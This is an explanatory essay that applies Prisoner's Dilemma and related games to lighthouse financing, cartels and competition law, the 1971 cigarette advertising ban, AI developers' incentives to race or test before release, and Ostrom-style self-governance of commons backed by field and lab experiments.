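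Candela and Geloso offer a better example of voluntary payment. In 1731 Robert Hamblin and David Avery set up a lightship, a moored vessel carrying a light, at the Nore in the Thames estuary. They raised money through advance subscriptions and collected payments at ports, charging larger ships more. Candela and Geloso find that the lightship made a profit without the state's help in collecting payments. Trinity House then opposed it, claiming it alone had the right to charge for such lights, and blocked plans for others.

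Some of the evidence for the subscriptions comes from newspaper articles by Hamblin, who had an interest in making the business look successful. Trinity House's opposition also makes it impossible to know whether shipowners would have kept paying once they were used to the light. Still, the case shows that the state could prevent private provision as well as support it. *The Lighthouse Debate and the Dynamics of Interventionism* argues that earlier government failures of this kind eventually led to the nationalisation of English lighthouses.

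The historian James Taylor, in *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State*, gives more weight to the owners' profits. Many grew rich on the tolls, and shipowners and merchants pressed the government to abolish private ownership, which it did in 1836.

Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, compared types of lighthouse owner just before this reform. In 1831 private lights charged an average of 0.714 pence per ton, and Trinity House lights 0.398 pence. After maintenance and collection costs, private owners kept 77 per cent of their revenue and Trinity House kept 45 per cent.

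This supports the shipowners' complaint, but it doesn't show what competing private lights would have charged, because the law protected the owners of private lights from competitors. Trinity House had also cut its rates after a parliamentary inquiry in 1822. Part of its advantage may have come from its size, since one agent in a port could collect for many lights almost as easily as for one.

Samuelson also objected to tolls even where an owner can make every ship pay. Serving one more ship costs a lighthouse nothing, so a toll that keeps a ship away wastes a benefit the light could have provided for free. Coase replied that few ships stayed away. By his rough estimates, British light dues in the early 1970s came to about 0.6 per cent of the cost of running the ships that paid them. He also thought shipowners watched lighthouse spending more closely because they paid for it.

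The 1836 reform did not affect the harbour authorities, which ran 38 lights in 1831, almost as many as Trinity House's 39. They charged only the ships that entered their harbours, and a single fee covered the lights, docks and piers. Dunn and colleagues estimate that harbour authorities' lights cost 44 per cent less to maintain than similar lights run by others, perhaps because the same people could look after both the lights and the docks. Most of the authorities were local commissions, and acts of Parliament gave them the power to charge.

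## When does the public gain or lose because rivals fail to cooperate?

The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma show only what the players get. When Tanya and Cinque both confess to robbing a bank, its customers may be glad that they go to prison. Mutual defection can be good or bad for the public, depending on how it affects people outside the game.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. The number of units people buy is 12 minus the price, so they buy 6 units at a price of 6 and 8 units at a price of 4. Each seller can charge only 6 or 4. If both charge the same, they split the sales equally. If not, everybody buys from the cheaper one.

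If both sellers charge 6, they take in 36, or 18 each. If both charge 4, they take in 32, or 16 each. If one charges 4 while the other charges 6, the one charging 4 takes in the whole 32.

| | Second seller charges 6 | Second seller charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller charges 6** | 18, 18 | 0, 32 |
| **First seller charges 4** | 32, 0 | 16, 16 |

Charging 4 is the dominant strategy. The payoffs are T = 32, R = 18, P = 16 and S = 0, so the sellers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price high.

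The buyers gain the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay. With this demand, the gain is half the number of units times the gap between 12 and the price, which comes to 18 at a price of 6 and 32 at a price of 4. When both sellers defect, they lose a total of 4 and the buyers gain 14. The net gain of 10 comes from two more sales, of units that cost nothing to make and are worth an average of 5 each to their buyers.

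If the sellers could charge any price, they would keep undercutting each other until the price reached their cost of zero. They would then earn nothing, and the buyers would gain 72.

Competition (antitrust) law therefore forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. The Sherman Act has banned such agreements in the United States since 1890, and the European Union's treaties contain a similar ban. Many competition authorities also offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess, much as the prosecutor does with Tanya and Cinque. A government can thus have good reason to fine herders for failing to cooperate and sellers for cooperating. The law is harder to apply to sellers who never discuss prices but keep them at 6 because each fears a price war. Sellers can sustain that price here if δ is at least 0.875.

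### Competition as a form of regulation

Law & Liberty's *Free Markets Are Ruthless Regulators* uses this kind of example to defend markets in general. In response to the common complaint that markets indulge selfishness, it argues that competition puts business owners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which frustrates their self-interest and uses it for the public's benefit. Owners give up most of their profits by lowering prices or improving products, because rivals would otherwise take their customers. They therefore try to escape the dilemma, and the essay quotes Adam Smith's remark that when people in the same trade meet, "the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public".

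The essay mainly criticizes the government-run cartel, in which businesses stay private but a public board sets prices and output. The United States tried this widely under the National Industrial Recovery Act during the Great Depression and still does it in parts of agriculture. Supporters say it protects wages from ruinous competition. Law & Liberty accepts that workers in the protected industry may gain, but objects that everyone else pays higher prices and the economy produces less. In the two-seller example, a board that fixed the price at 6 would give the industry 4 more to share with its workers and cost buyers 14.

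This is a strong argument when buyers can judge what they are getting and nobody else is harmed. The essay mentions pollution as a dilemma that harms society as well as the players. Suppose each sale does 6 units of damage to people who neither make nor buy the product. Counting everyone, society gains 18 at a price of 6 but 16 at a price of 4, because competition leads to two more sales. Whenever the damage is more than 5 per sale, the public is better off if the sellers collude. But a tax that raised the price to 6 would reduce sales just as much, and the public would get the revenue.

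### The paradox of cooperation

Defenders of markets often argue that people can escape dilemmas without a government, through talk, reputation and private penalties. Sellers can use the same methods against their customers, including the kind of deposits that could save the herders' meadow. Suppose each seller leaves 17 units with a trade association and forfeits them by charging 4 instead of 6. A lone undercutter then earns 15 instead of 32, and two undercutters lose 1 each, so charging 6 becomes the dominant strategy.

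In 1999 the economists Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter argued that a society that can use norms to enforce good outcomes will also be prone to certain kinds of cartel. They called this the "paradox of cooperation". They were responding to libertarians who want to replace the state with private defence agencies. People would pay competing agencies to protect them, and the agencies would send disputes between their customers to arbitrators. Cowen and Sutter think agencies that cooperate well enough to avoid fighting could also collude, and would end up as a government.

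Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham replied that arbitrating disputes and maintaining a cartel are very different tasks. An agency that accepts arbitration avoids a costly fight, so it has its own reasons to keep accepting it. An agency in a cartel gains by undercutting the others, so the cartel has to overcome a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agencies might therefore cooperate on arbitration but fail to sustain a cartel.

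The examples give this reply some support. The two herders gain 10 each by cooperating, and any penalty above 1 is enough to make them cooperate. The two sellers gain only 2 each, and they cooperate only if the penalty is above 16.

*Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter, 2005) accepts that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argues that arbitration takes a good deal too. When customers of two agencies clash, each agency most wants the other to back down, but would rather back down than fight. This is a game of Chicken, and an arbitrator can settle who gives way. But somebody has to choose the arbitrators, write the rules and expel agencies that ignore a ruling.

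Agencies that have organised this much can refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer. The newcomer must then fight over every dispute or keep backing down, and it will lose customers either way. A member that made its own deal with the newcomer would risk expulsion, and its customers might leave for a tougher agency. Members therefore have less reason to defect than they would in a price-fixing cartel. Cowen and Sutter admit that the agencies might not be able to fix prices at first.

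Their historical examples are merchant guilds and American college sport. Medieval guilds organised boycotts of cities whose rulers had seized merchants' property. Boycotts were hard to maintain because, once most merchants had left, the ruler valued the remaining trade so highly that a few merchants could safely return. Guilds deterred them by threatening expulsion. The guilds had built this power to protect merchants, but often used it to keep out competitors.

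American colleges founded what became the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. In 1952 it adopted penalties for members that paid their players, and for decades it limited players' compensation to tuition, room and board, even as the biggest programmes earned millions of dollars. Competition law did much more than any rival association to weaken this cartel, through a Supreme Court ruling in 2021 and a legal settlement that allowed colleges to pay athletes directly from 2025.

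These cases show that groups can turn a useful organisation into a cartel, but not how often they do. Cowen and Sutter also take the existence of governments all over the world as a sign that cooperating to coerce people is fairly easy. But many states grew through conquest rather than in the way they describe. The danger of a cartel is smaller for groups with nothing to sell. Residents who organise to build a levee have no customers to overcharge, whereas fishers who agree to catch less may both protect the fish and raise the price.

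### Did an advertising ban help the cigarette companies?

In January 1971 the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. According to a familiar textbook account, the ban freed the companies from a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 in profit. Each can spend 20 on commercials that attract no new smokers but take 30 from a rival that doesn't advertise. Each earns 50 if neither advertises and 30 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 60 and the other earns 20. Both therefore advertise, and a ban raises each company's profit from 30 to 50.

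A 1979 article in the Cato Institute's archive described the ban as one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. Economists have since tested parts of this account.

The example assumes that advertising mainly moves smokers from one brand to another. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports this. It finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes before or after the ban, but increased competition between the companies before 1971. If advertising had brought in new smokers for every brand, each company would have helped its rivals by advertising, and a ban could have hurt them all.

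The evidence on profits is mixed. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, concluded that the ban reduced competition and found that the industry's profits rose. A 1988 study of tobacco companies' share prices also suggested that investors expected the ban to help the companies. But share prices respond to many things, and a law can take so long to pass that it is hard to say when investors learned of it. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, re-examined the ban with such problems in mind and found no sign that it had raised the returns on tobacco shares, which conflicts with an earlier study's results.

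Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, used data for 1963 to 2002 to estimate the cheapest mix of labour, materials, equipment and advertising for achieving a given level of sales. Before the ban, about 70 per cent of the industry's advertising messages went out on television and radio. They estimated that the industry as a whole would have done best with no television or radio advertising. After the ban, the waste from using the wrong mix of inputs fell by about 89 per cent, and total waste fell by about half.

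We would expect this result if the companies had been in a dilemma, but Iwasaki and Tremblay call their test indirect. A direct test would need to show that one company could have gained by advertising while the others held back, and economists never had a chance to observe this. The study also measures output by inflation-adjusted sales, so if the ban weakened competition and let companies raise prices, some of the apparent saving may have been higher prices.

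The companies did not keep their savings for long, either. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* (2013) reports that their spending on advertising dropped sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. They had moved to other kinds of promotion. If the two companies in the example each put the 20 they saved into equally combative magazine advertisements and coupons, they would again earn 30 each.

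The ban also took anti-smoking messages off the air. According to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, broadcasters had to run one of these messages for every four cigarette commercials from 1968 through 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* attributes a fall of nearly 7 per cent in cigarette sales to the messages, and says that by 1970 the companies were ready to give up their commercials voluntarily if the messages stopped too. Sales then rose by 4.1 per cent from 1971 through 1973. The companies may therefore have gained more from the removal of the anti-smoking messages than from no longer competing with one another through commercials.

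Together, the studies provide stronger evidence that broadcast advertising was a prisoner's dilemma for the companies than that the ban got them out of it or made them richer.

The effects on the public were mixed too. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brands more after the ban, which protects established companies from new ones. Weaker competition is usually bad for the public, but with cigarettes it could help if it raised prices and reduced smoking, which Iwasaki and Tremblay cite as causing an estimated 400,000 deaths a year in the United States. The ban's direct effect on smoking was probably small. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, compared countries and concluded that comprehensive advertising bans can reduce smoking, while limited ones have little or no effect.

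### AI developers and the pressure to release early

Many people now describe competition between AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as a Prisoner's Dilemma over safety. The economics blog econlife (2026) calls pausing AI development "a classic prisoner's dilemma quandary" because an American company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals, and if every American company paused, China could take over. Dasdan (2025) argues more formally in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that each developer does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do.

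This is true only if a developer would want to press ahead even if it knew all its rivals had stopped. Whether it would depends partly on how dangerous the technology is to the developer itself.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a new AI system now or test it first and release it in the next period. The system may be unsafe. Releasing an unsafe system causes a disaster, after which the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. Testing can reveal the danger before release, but a firm that releases first keeps most of the market if its rival joins later.

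Suppose serving the whole market safely earns 100 a period, and a disaster costs the firms 100 in total. Also assume that testing always detects an unsafe system, that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a firm that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market. The model's formulas then give these average profits for one firm.

| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Releases alone | Both wait | Both release | Waits alone |
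|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68 | 30 | 40 | 12 |
| 52% | 34.4 | 24 | 22 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 12 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 70% | -16 | 15 | -5 | 6 |

At 52 per cent, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both release immediately. At 60 per cent, they are in an assurance game, and each releases immediately only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues say that fear of missing out drives this race. At 70 per cent, waiting is the dominant strategy, so there is no race.

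The Prisoner's Dilemma arises only in a narrow range of risks, from 50 to about 57 per cent. If a disaster cost the firms 900 instead of 100, the range would be from 10 to about 13 per cent. The range widens if the first firm has a bigger advantage or if the two systems are more similar. Similarity matters because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, and the firms will have to share the market.

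The 40 per cent case may be the worst for the public, even though the firms face no dilemma. Both prefer to release at once, so an agreement between them would not slow them down. Suppose buyers also gain 100 a period from a safe system. Waiting is then better for society if a disaster would do more than 300 in damage, but the firms pay only 100 of it. Choi and colleagues would make firms pay the same share of the damage as they receive of the benefits, which is half here. This works only if the firms can afford to pay.

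Competition can also make firms too cautious. When testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to release its system and show whether the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 58 per cent chance of danger, tests catch 60 per cent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps 60 per cent of the market. A firm then earns 16.8 by waiting while the other releases, 13 if both release, 9.2 by releasing alone and 2.4 if both wait. These payoffs form a game of Chicken in which cooperating means taking the risk of releasing.

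### Racing towards a prize worth less than nothing

A firm in that model can avoid a disaster by staying out of the market, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers a catastrophe that would hit everyone. In this second model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and spends a larger share on speed as more firms join. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the average value of reaching AGI, allowing for the risk of catastrophe, is negative.

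Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from the catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Two of the three economists work at the Harris School.

A much simpler game shows how this can happen. Two firms each choose whether to race to AGI or stop. Reaching AGI first is worth 100 if it goes well, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the winner causes a catastrophe and each firm loses 200. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

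| | Second firm stops | Second firm races |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm stops** | 0, 0 | -80, -20 |
| **First firm races** | -20, -80 | -50, -50 |

A firm that races alone is certain to win but still loses 20 on average. If the other firm is racing, however, joining in reduces the loss from 80 to 50, so this is an assurance game. If the chance of catastrophe were 25 per cent, racing alone would be worth 25 on average, and the firms would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

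*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calculates when the race becomes an assurance game. If winning is a gain of W and a catastrophe is a loss of D, the change happens once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is one-third in the example above, and 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The post argues that developers who take the danger seriously could therefore keep an agreement to stop, even without penalties for breaking it, as long as each could check that the others had stopped.

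This conclusion holds only if the developers have similar views of the risk. In the example, a firm that puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent will race whatever its rival does. A firm that puts it at 40 per cent would like to stop, but will also race if it knows what its rival thinks. Eggers's peaceful "moderates" attack the "dominators" for the same reason.

In the full model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose how much to spend on speed, not just whether to race, so the model doesn't exactly match either game. If one firm could credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals would slow down too, which would not happen in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. But the commitment would have to be binding because the firm would otherwise be tempted to speed up again, and that temptation does resemble the dilemma.

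Their remedies include having fewer firms and a cautious public project that competes with the private ones. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can also reduce the risk, because each firm can spend more on safety without losing as much speed.

### Restraint, promises and competition law

Developers sometimes hold back on their own. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. This counts against the idea that a developer always does best to release at once. It is weaker evidence that a developer will fall behind for the public's sake, because a badly behaved product can also hurt its seller, and OpenAI released a later model in November. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, by contrast, dropped earlier commitments to pause development unilaterally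 in February 2026.

On September 29, 2026, developers also signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If the developers are in an assurance game, auditors might help a great deal by showing each company that the others are being careful. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an audit would help only if failing it hurt the company. In either case, having a safety team and an auditor does not limit how fast a company works.

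An agreement to slow down would do that, but it could break competition law. Rivals who jointly delay a product are restricting supply, as the two sellers do when they charge 6, and any cartel could say that it was acting for safety. In 1978 a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price told the US Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court ruled that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. European law is somewhat more flexible, and can allow an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit.

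Developers can avoid this problem by asking the government to impose the same limits on all of them. The Harris School of Public Policy suggests this may be why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race. As with the cigarette companies, the firms' support for a rule does not show whether the rule will help anyone else.

The 52 per cent case in the model by Choi and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. If both firms agree to wait, their combined profit rises from 44 to 48, while buyers' average gain over the two periods falls from 96 to 48, assuming they gain 100 a period from a safe system. On those figures alone, a competition authority would have good reason to forbid the agreement. But if a disaster would cause more than about 185 in damage, society is better off when the firms wait.

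## When do an outside authority's penalties work better than rules people make themselves?

A competition authority can mistake a useful safety agreement for a cartel, and an agency policing a meadow can make mistakes too. The agency whose fine solved the two herders' problem caught every offender and never punished anyone else. Ostrom also analyzed what happens when the agency is less reliable, and what the herders could arrange themselves instead.

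### An authority that makes mistakes

Suppose the agency fines overgrazers 2 units but judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time. It fines an overgrazer with probability 0.7 and an innocent herder with probability 0.3, so the average fine is 1.4 units for an overgrazer and 0.6 for an innocent herder.

| | Second herder cooperates | Second herder defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First herder cooperates** | 9.4, 9.4 | -1.6, 9.6 |
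| **First herder defects** | 9.6, -1.6 | -1.4, -1.4 |

Defection is dominant again, because 9.6 is more than 9.4 and a loss of 1.4 is better than a loss of 1.6. Both herders overgraze and lose 1.4 each, when they would have broken even with no agency at all. (Ostrom's text gives the loss as 1.6, but her payoffs give 1.4.)

To find how accurate the agency must be, let a be the probability that it judges a herder correctly and F the size of the fine. An overgrazer pays aF on average and an innocent herder pays (1 − a)F. Overgrazing earns a herder 1 extra unit whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant when aF − (1 − a)F is greater than 1, or

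**a > 1/2 + 1/(2F).**

The agency must be right more than 75 per cent of the time if the fine is 2, but only more than 55 per cent if the fine is 10. Ostrom's agency could therefore protect the meadow without becoming more accurate, by raising the fine above 2.5. But it would still fine some innocent herders by mistake, and a higher fine would cost them more.

| Accuracy | Fine needed (just above) | Average loss to an innocent herder |
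|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 75% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 55% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 52% | 25 | 12 |

If the agency is right 55 per cent of the time, two herders who both obey the rules keep only 5.5 of the 10 units they each earn. If it is right 52 per cent of the time, they each lose 2 units overall and would be better off ruining the meadow. An agency that was right half the time could not deter anyone, because innocent and guilty herders would pay the same fines on average.

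In the formula, the agency's two possible mistakes are equally likely, but they do different amounts of harm. If an agency never fined an innocent herder, a fine of 2 would work even if the agency missed nearly half the offenders, and a fine of 10 would work even if it missed nearly nine in ten. Herders who obeyed would lose nothing. An agency with few inspectors therefore does better if it fines people only on strong evidence.

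### A contract the herders write themselves

In Ostrom's alternative, the herders negotiate before the season starts. They agree to graze half the limit each and to share the cost of paying someone to enforce the agreement. If the enforcer charges 4 units, each herder earns 8. If either refuses to sign, they play the original game and earn nothing, so each gains by signing as long as his share of the fee is less than 10.

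The herders can protect themselves by refusing to hire an enforcer who charges too much or has a poor record, but an agency can fine them whether or not they want it there. If several people offer to do the job, the herders can choose the cheapest, while a lone enforcer could charge almost the full 20 units.

Ostrom assumes that the herders would agree to equal shares because either would veto anything else. But a herder offered 6 units while the other took 14 would still do better to accept than to earn nothing. If both held out for the larger share, they could end up with no contract, like Coase's rancher and farmer.

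Ostrom also assumes that the enforcer never fails, the same assumption she criticises in the case for central control. If the herders' enforcer were right only 70 per cent of the time and the penalty were 2, they would overgraze as before and have to pay his fee as well. But they would have a strong reason to notice the problem in advance and set a higher penalty or hire someone else. Ostrom admits that such contracts can also go wrong if the herders misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed or the enforcer breaks his promise to act.

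The enforcer is still an outsider, who could be a judge or a private arbitrator of the kind businesses often use to settle disputes. Ostrom's example therefore shows that the people who enforce a rule don't have to be the ones who write it, not that people can do without outside enforcement.

### What people on the spot know

Ostrom expects the herders to have better information than an agency. They use the same meadow every year, so they know roughly how many animals it can feed. They also see one another's animals and have a reason to report a neighbour who grazes too many. An agency has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their work.

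The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a broader argument of this kind against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. A planner has to rely on statistics, which lump together things whose differences may matter. Hayek concluded that planners must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

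Suppose an occasional inspector is right 70 per cent of the time, while neighbours who are there every day are right 90 per cent of the time. By the accuracy formula, the neighbours can deter overgrazing with a fine half as large, and an innocent herder loses an average of 0.125 a season to mistaken fines instead of 0.75.

Local knowledge has its limits, though. Hayek accepted that experts may be the best judges of scientific questions. Fishers may know where the fish gather in October, but a biologist can better predict whether any will be left in ten years. Hayek also thought that the man on the spot needed information about the wider economy, which he could get from prices, but herders who share a meadow don't pay a price for the grass. And a neighbour who knows who overgrazed may lie to protect a cousin or hurt a rival.

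### The fishers of Alanya

Ostrom illustrates the use of local knowledge with Alanya, a town on Turkey's Mediterranean coast where about 100 people fished from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently. Competition for good spots also raised their costs and made each boat's catch harder to predict.

About half the fishers belonged to a cooperative, and its members spent more than ten years working out a better system. Each September they listed the licensed fishers and the named fishing sites, which were far enough apart that a net at one site would not block fish heading for the next. The fishers drew lots for their starting sites. Each then moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so they all had an equal chance at the best spots.

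SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file last updated in 2025, reports 34 fishing sites for 37 boats in 1983. Crews who drew no site rested, mended their nets or fished with lines until their turn came. With three boats left out at a time, each boat missed about one day in twelve.

Cheating was easy to detect because a fisher with the right to a good site would be there early in the morning and would find anyone who had taken his place. The others would support him, because they wanted the same protection when their turn came. The few disputes were easy to settle in the local coffeehouse. Ostrom thinks officials could not have designed such a system unless they had assigned staff to fish there full time.

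The state still played a part. National law gave fishing cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and each year the fishers left a signed copy of their agreement with the mayor and the gendarmerie, the rural police. According to SES Library, the agreement was not legally binding and these officials were unlikely to enforce it. To uphold it, the fishers relied on social pressure and sometimes threats of violence.

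Çelik and Sağbaş (2020) give the police a larger role in *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi* (Managing Common Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons), which draws on long interviews with nine fishers. They report that in the 1960s some of the town's leading residents had claimed the best fishing grounds. When other fishers founded the cooperative in 1969, these residents refused to join because its rules would end their control. The founders went to the gendarmerie and used the law to force them to join and obey.

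If this is right, a famous example of self-governance began with outside coercion of the people who obstructed it. But the interviews took place decades after the events, and SES Library describes the cooperative as having no legal power over all the fishers. Çelik and Sağbaş also found that the lottery was no longer needed. Fewer people have wanted to fish since the early 2000s, and the 50 or so remaining fishers manage without it.

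The Alanya fishers' problem was also easier to solve than the herders'. They had to decide who would fish where, and their rules set no limit on the total catch. Two crews who want the same spot are in something like a game of Chicken, because neither wants a fight. Several fishers interviewed said that taking turns had also reduced overfishing, but the case is better evidence that people can share fishing spots than that they will agree to catch less.

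### National laws and local rules

A government can help people run a resource by keeping others out. At the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, also in Turkey, national law gives a cooperative the exclusive right to the fish. All the local fishers belong to it, and they patrol the boundaries and decide what equipment to allow. SES Library reports that fishing there has not come close to the lagoon's sustainable limit.

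An unenforced law can have the opposite of its intended effect. In July 2010, Turkey declared six no-fishing zones in Gökova Bay to help small-scale fishers. According to the American Fisheries Society's *From Catastrophe to Recovery*, illegal fishing then increased because there was no enforcement. In 2012, a conservation charity began training and employing local fishers as rangers to watch the zones, and the society now counts the bay among its success stories.

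*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Villagers' rules limiting the use of forests and fisheries lost their legal force, but governments lacked the money and staff to enforce rules of their own. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) explains that resources that had belonged to a particular group became open to everybody in practice. Some countries paid their foresters so little that many took bribes.

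Ostrom also cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who ran their own systems, built from mud, rock and sticks, grew more than farmers who depended on government systems with modern concrete and iron headworks. Better engineering did not make up for whatever disadvantages the government systems had, though those disadvantages may have come from larger or more difficult sites rather than from government management.

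A recent theoretical model suggests that a government's treatment of local enforcers affects cooperation. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) simulate a Prisoner's Dilemma in which some players give up part of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators, while an outside institution can reward or punish anyone. Of the institution's penalties, only those on defectors consistently helped. Cooperation fell when the institution also penalised the players who punished or rewarded others. Rewarding these players raised cooperation, while rewarding players who only cooperated made little difference.

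### A quota in rural Colombia

An outside rule might also make people less willing to restrain themselves. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested this with 112 people in rural Colombia who depended on local forests. Players in groups of eight each chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering more earned a player more but made the water worse for the whole group. The group did best if each player chose one month. If everyone acted selfishly, each would choose six and earn about a quarter as much.

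At first nobody could talk, and people chose about 4.4 months on average. After eight to eleven rounds, nine of the groups could talk for three minutes before each round. The other five groups still couldn't talk, but now faced a quota of one month. Each person in those five groups had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected, and the fine was 100 points for every month over the quota.

That fine averages 6.25 points for each extra month. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a person in a group where everyone else obeyed would gain about 43 points from a second month, so the fine was about seven times too small to remove the incentive to disobey. In theory, it should still have helped a little by reducing the number of months a selfish person would choose from six to five.

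The quota worked well for a few rounds, then its effect wore off. People under the quota chose 2.6 months on average in the first three rounds and 4.1 in the last three. Their earnings after fines rose from 403 points a round just before the quota to 537 just after it began, but ended at 366. The groups that talked chose 3.5 months on average and did not slip back. By the end they were earning about 26 per cent more than the groups with the quota.

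Cardenas and colleagues think the quota crowded out people's concern for one another. To measure this concern, they compared each person's choice with the one that would have earned that person the most, given what the others did. Just before the quota, people spent 3.5 fewer months gathering firewood than would have earned them the most. By the end, the gap was 1.7 months. One of the five groups kept almost entirely to the quota and earned 641 points a round. In the other four, the gap had nearly disappeared, and earnings had fallen from 373 to 296 points.

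One possible explanation is that a rule makes restraint seem like the regulator's responsibility. Payments may have a similar effect. Cardenas and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community when nobody offered them compensation.

The experiment is stronger evidence against weak enforcement than against outside authority. People earned more across all the rounds with the quota than they had before it, 449 points against 377. No group had both a quota and a chance to talk, although real villagers can discuss a regulation freely. No group continued with neither, so we can't tell how much people would have changed anyway. With only five groups under the quota, one unusual group makes a large difference to the averages.

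### People who punish one another

Groups can also enforce cooperation by letting their members punish one another. In theory, each member should leave the punishing to others, because whoever punishes a free rider gives something up while everyone else benefits. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders anyway. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others paid to reduce that person's earnings.

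The experiment used a public goods game like the one with the doubled pot, with ten rounds in which people could punish each other and ten in which they could not. Ten groups of four stayed together throughout, while another 72 people changed groups after every round. Punishment raised the average contribution from about 38 to 85 per cent of people's money in the fixed groups, and from about 19 to 58 per cent in the changing ones. The second increase is more surprising because the punishers had little to gain from improving the behaviour of people they might not meet again.

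Punishment by peers works less well when people can retaliate. Nikiforakis adapted an earlier experiment to let people punish those who had punished them. Contributions then declined at about the same rate as when nobody could punish.

Some people also punish those who cooperate. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported a similar experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In some places, people often paid to punish others who had given at least as much as they had. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Punishing cooperators was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating, and where the rule of law was weaker. With only 16 cities, it is hard to say what caused what, but the pattern suggests that private punishment is not a dependable substitute for government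 where the state works badly.

Punishment lowers a group's earnings at first, because there are many free riders to punish. Over 50 rounds, Gächter and two colleagues found that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, because in later rounds the threat alone was usually enough to deter free riding. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) warn that the early losses could last in real life. If hunters injure a lazy companion, the group catches less the next day, eats less and grows weaker. It might never recover enough to enjoy the later gains.

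In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose before each of 30 rounds whether to join a group with penalties and rewards or one without. Only about 37 per cent chose the group with penalties at first, but about 93 per cent did by the end. By then its members were contributing nearly all their money, while the few people left in the other group contributed almost nothing.

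Defenders of markets can take this as a sign that good rules attract people without anyone imposing them. But the participants could switch groups for free, and people who stayed away got no share of what the other group produced. A levee, by contrast, still protects a flood plain resident who stays out of the agreement to build it.

### One person with the power to punish

Putting one person in charge of penalties avoids feuds and saves everyone else the trouble of punishing, but someone has to choose that person. In 2011 Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman reported an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers, in which one member of each group could fine the others. People contributed more when they had elected this member than when the experimenters had picked one by lottery. The power to fine was the same in both cases, so how someone gets that power seems to affect how much people contribute.

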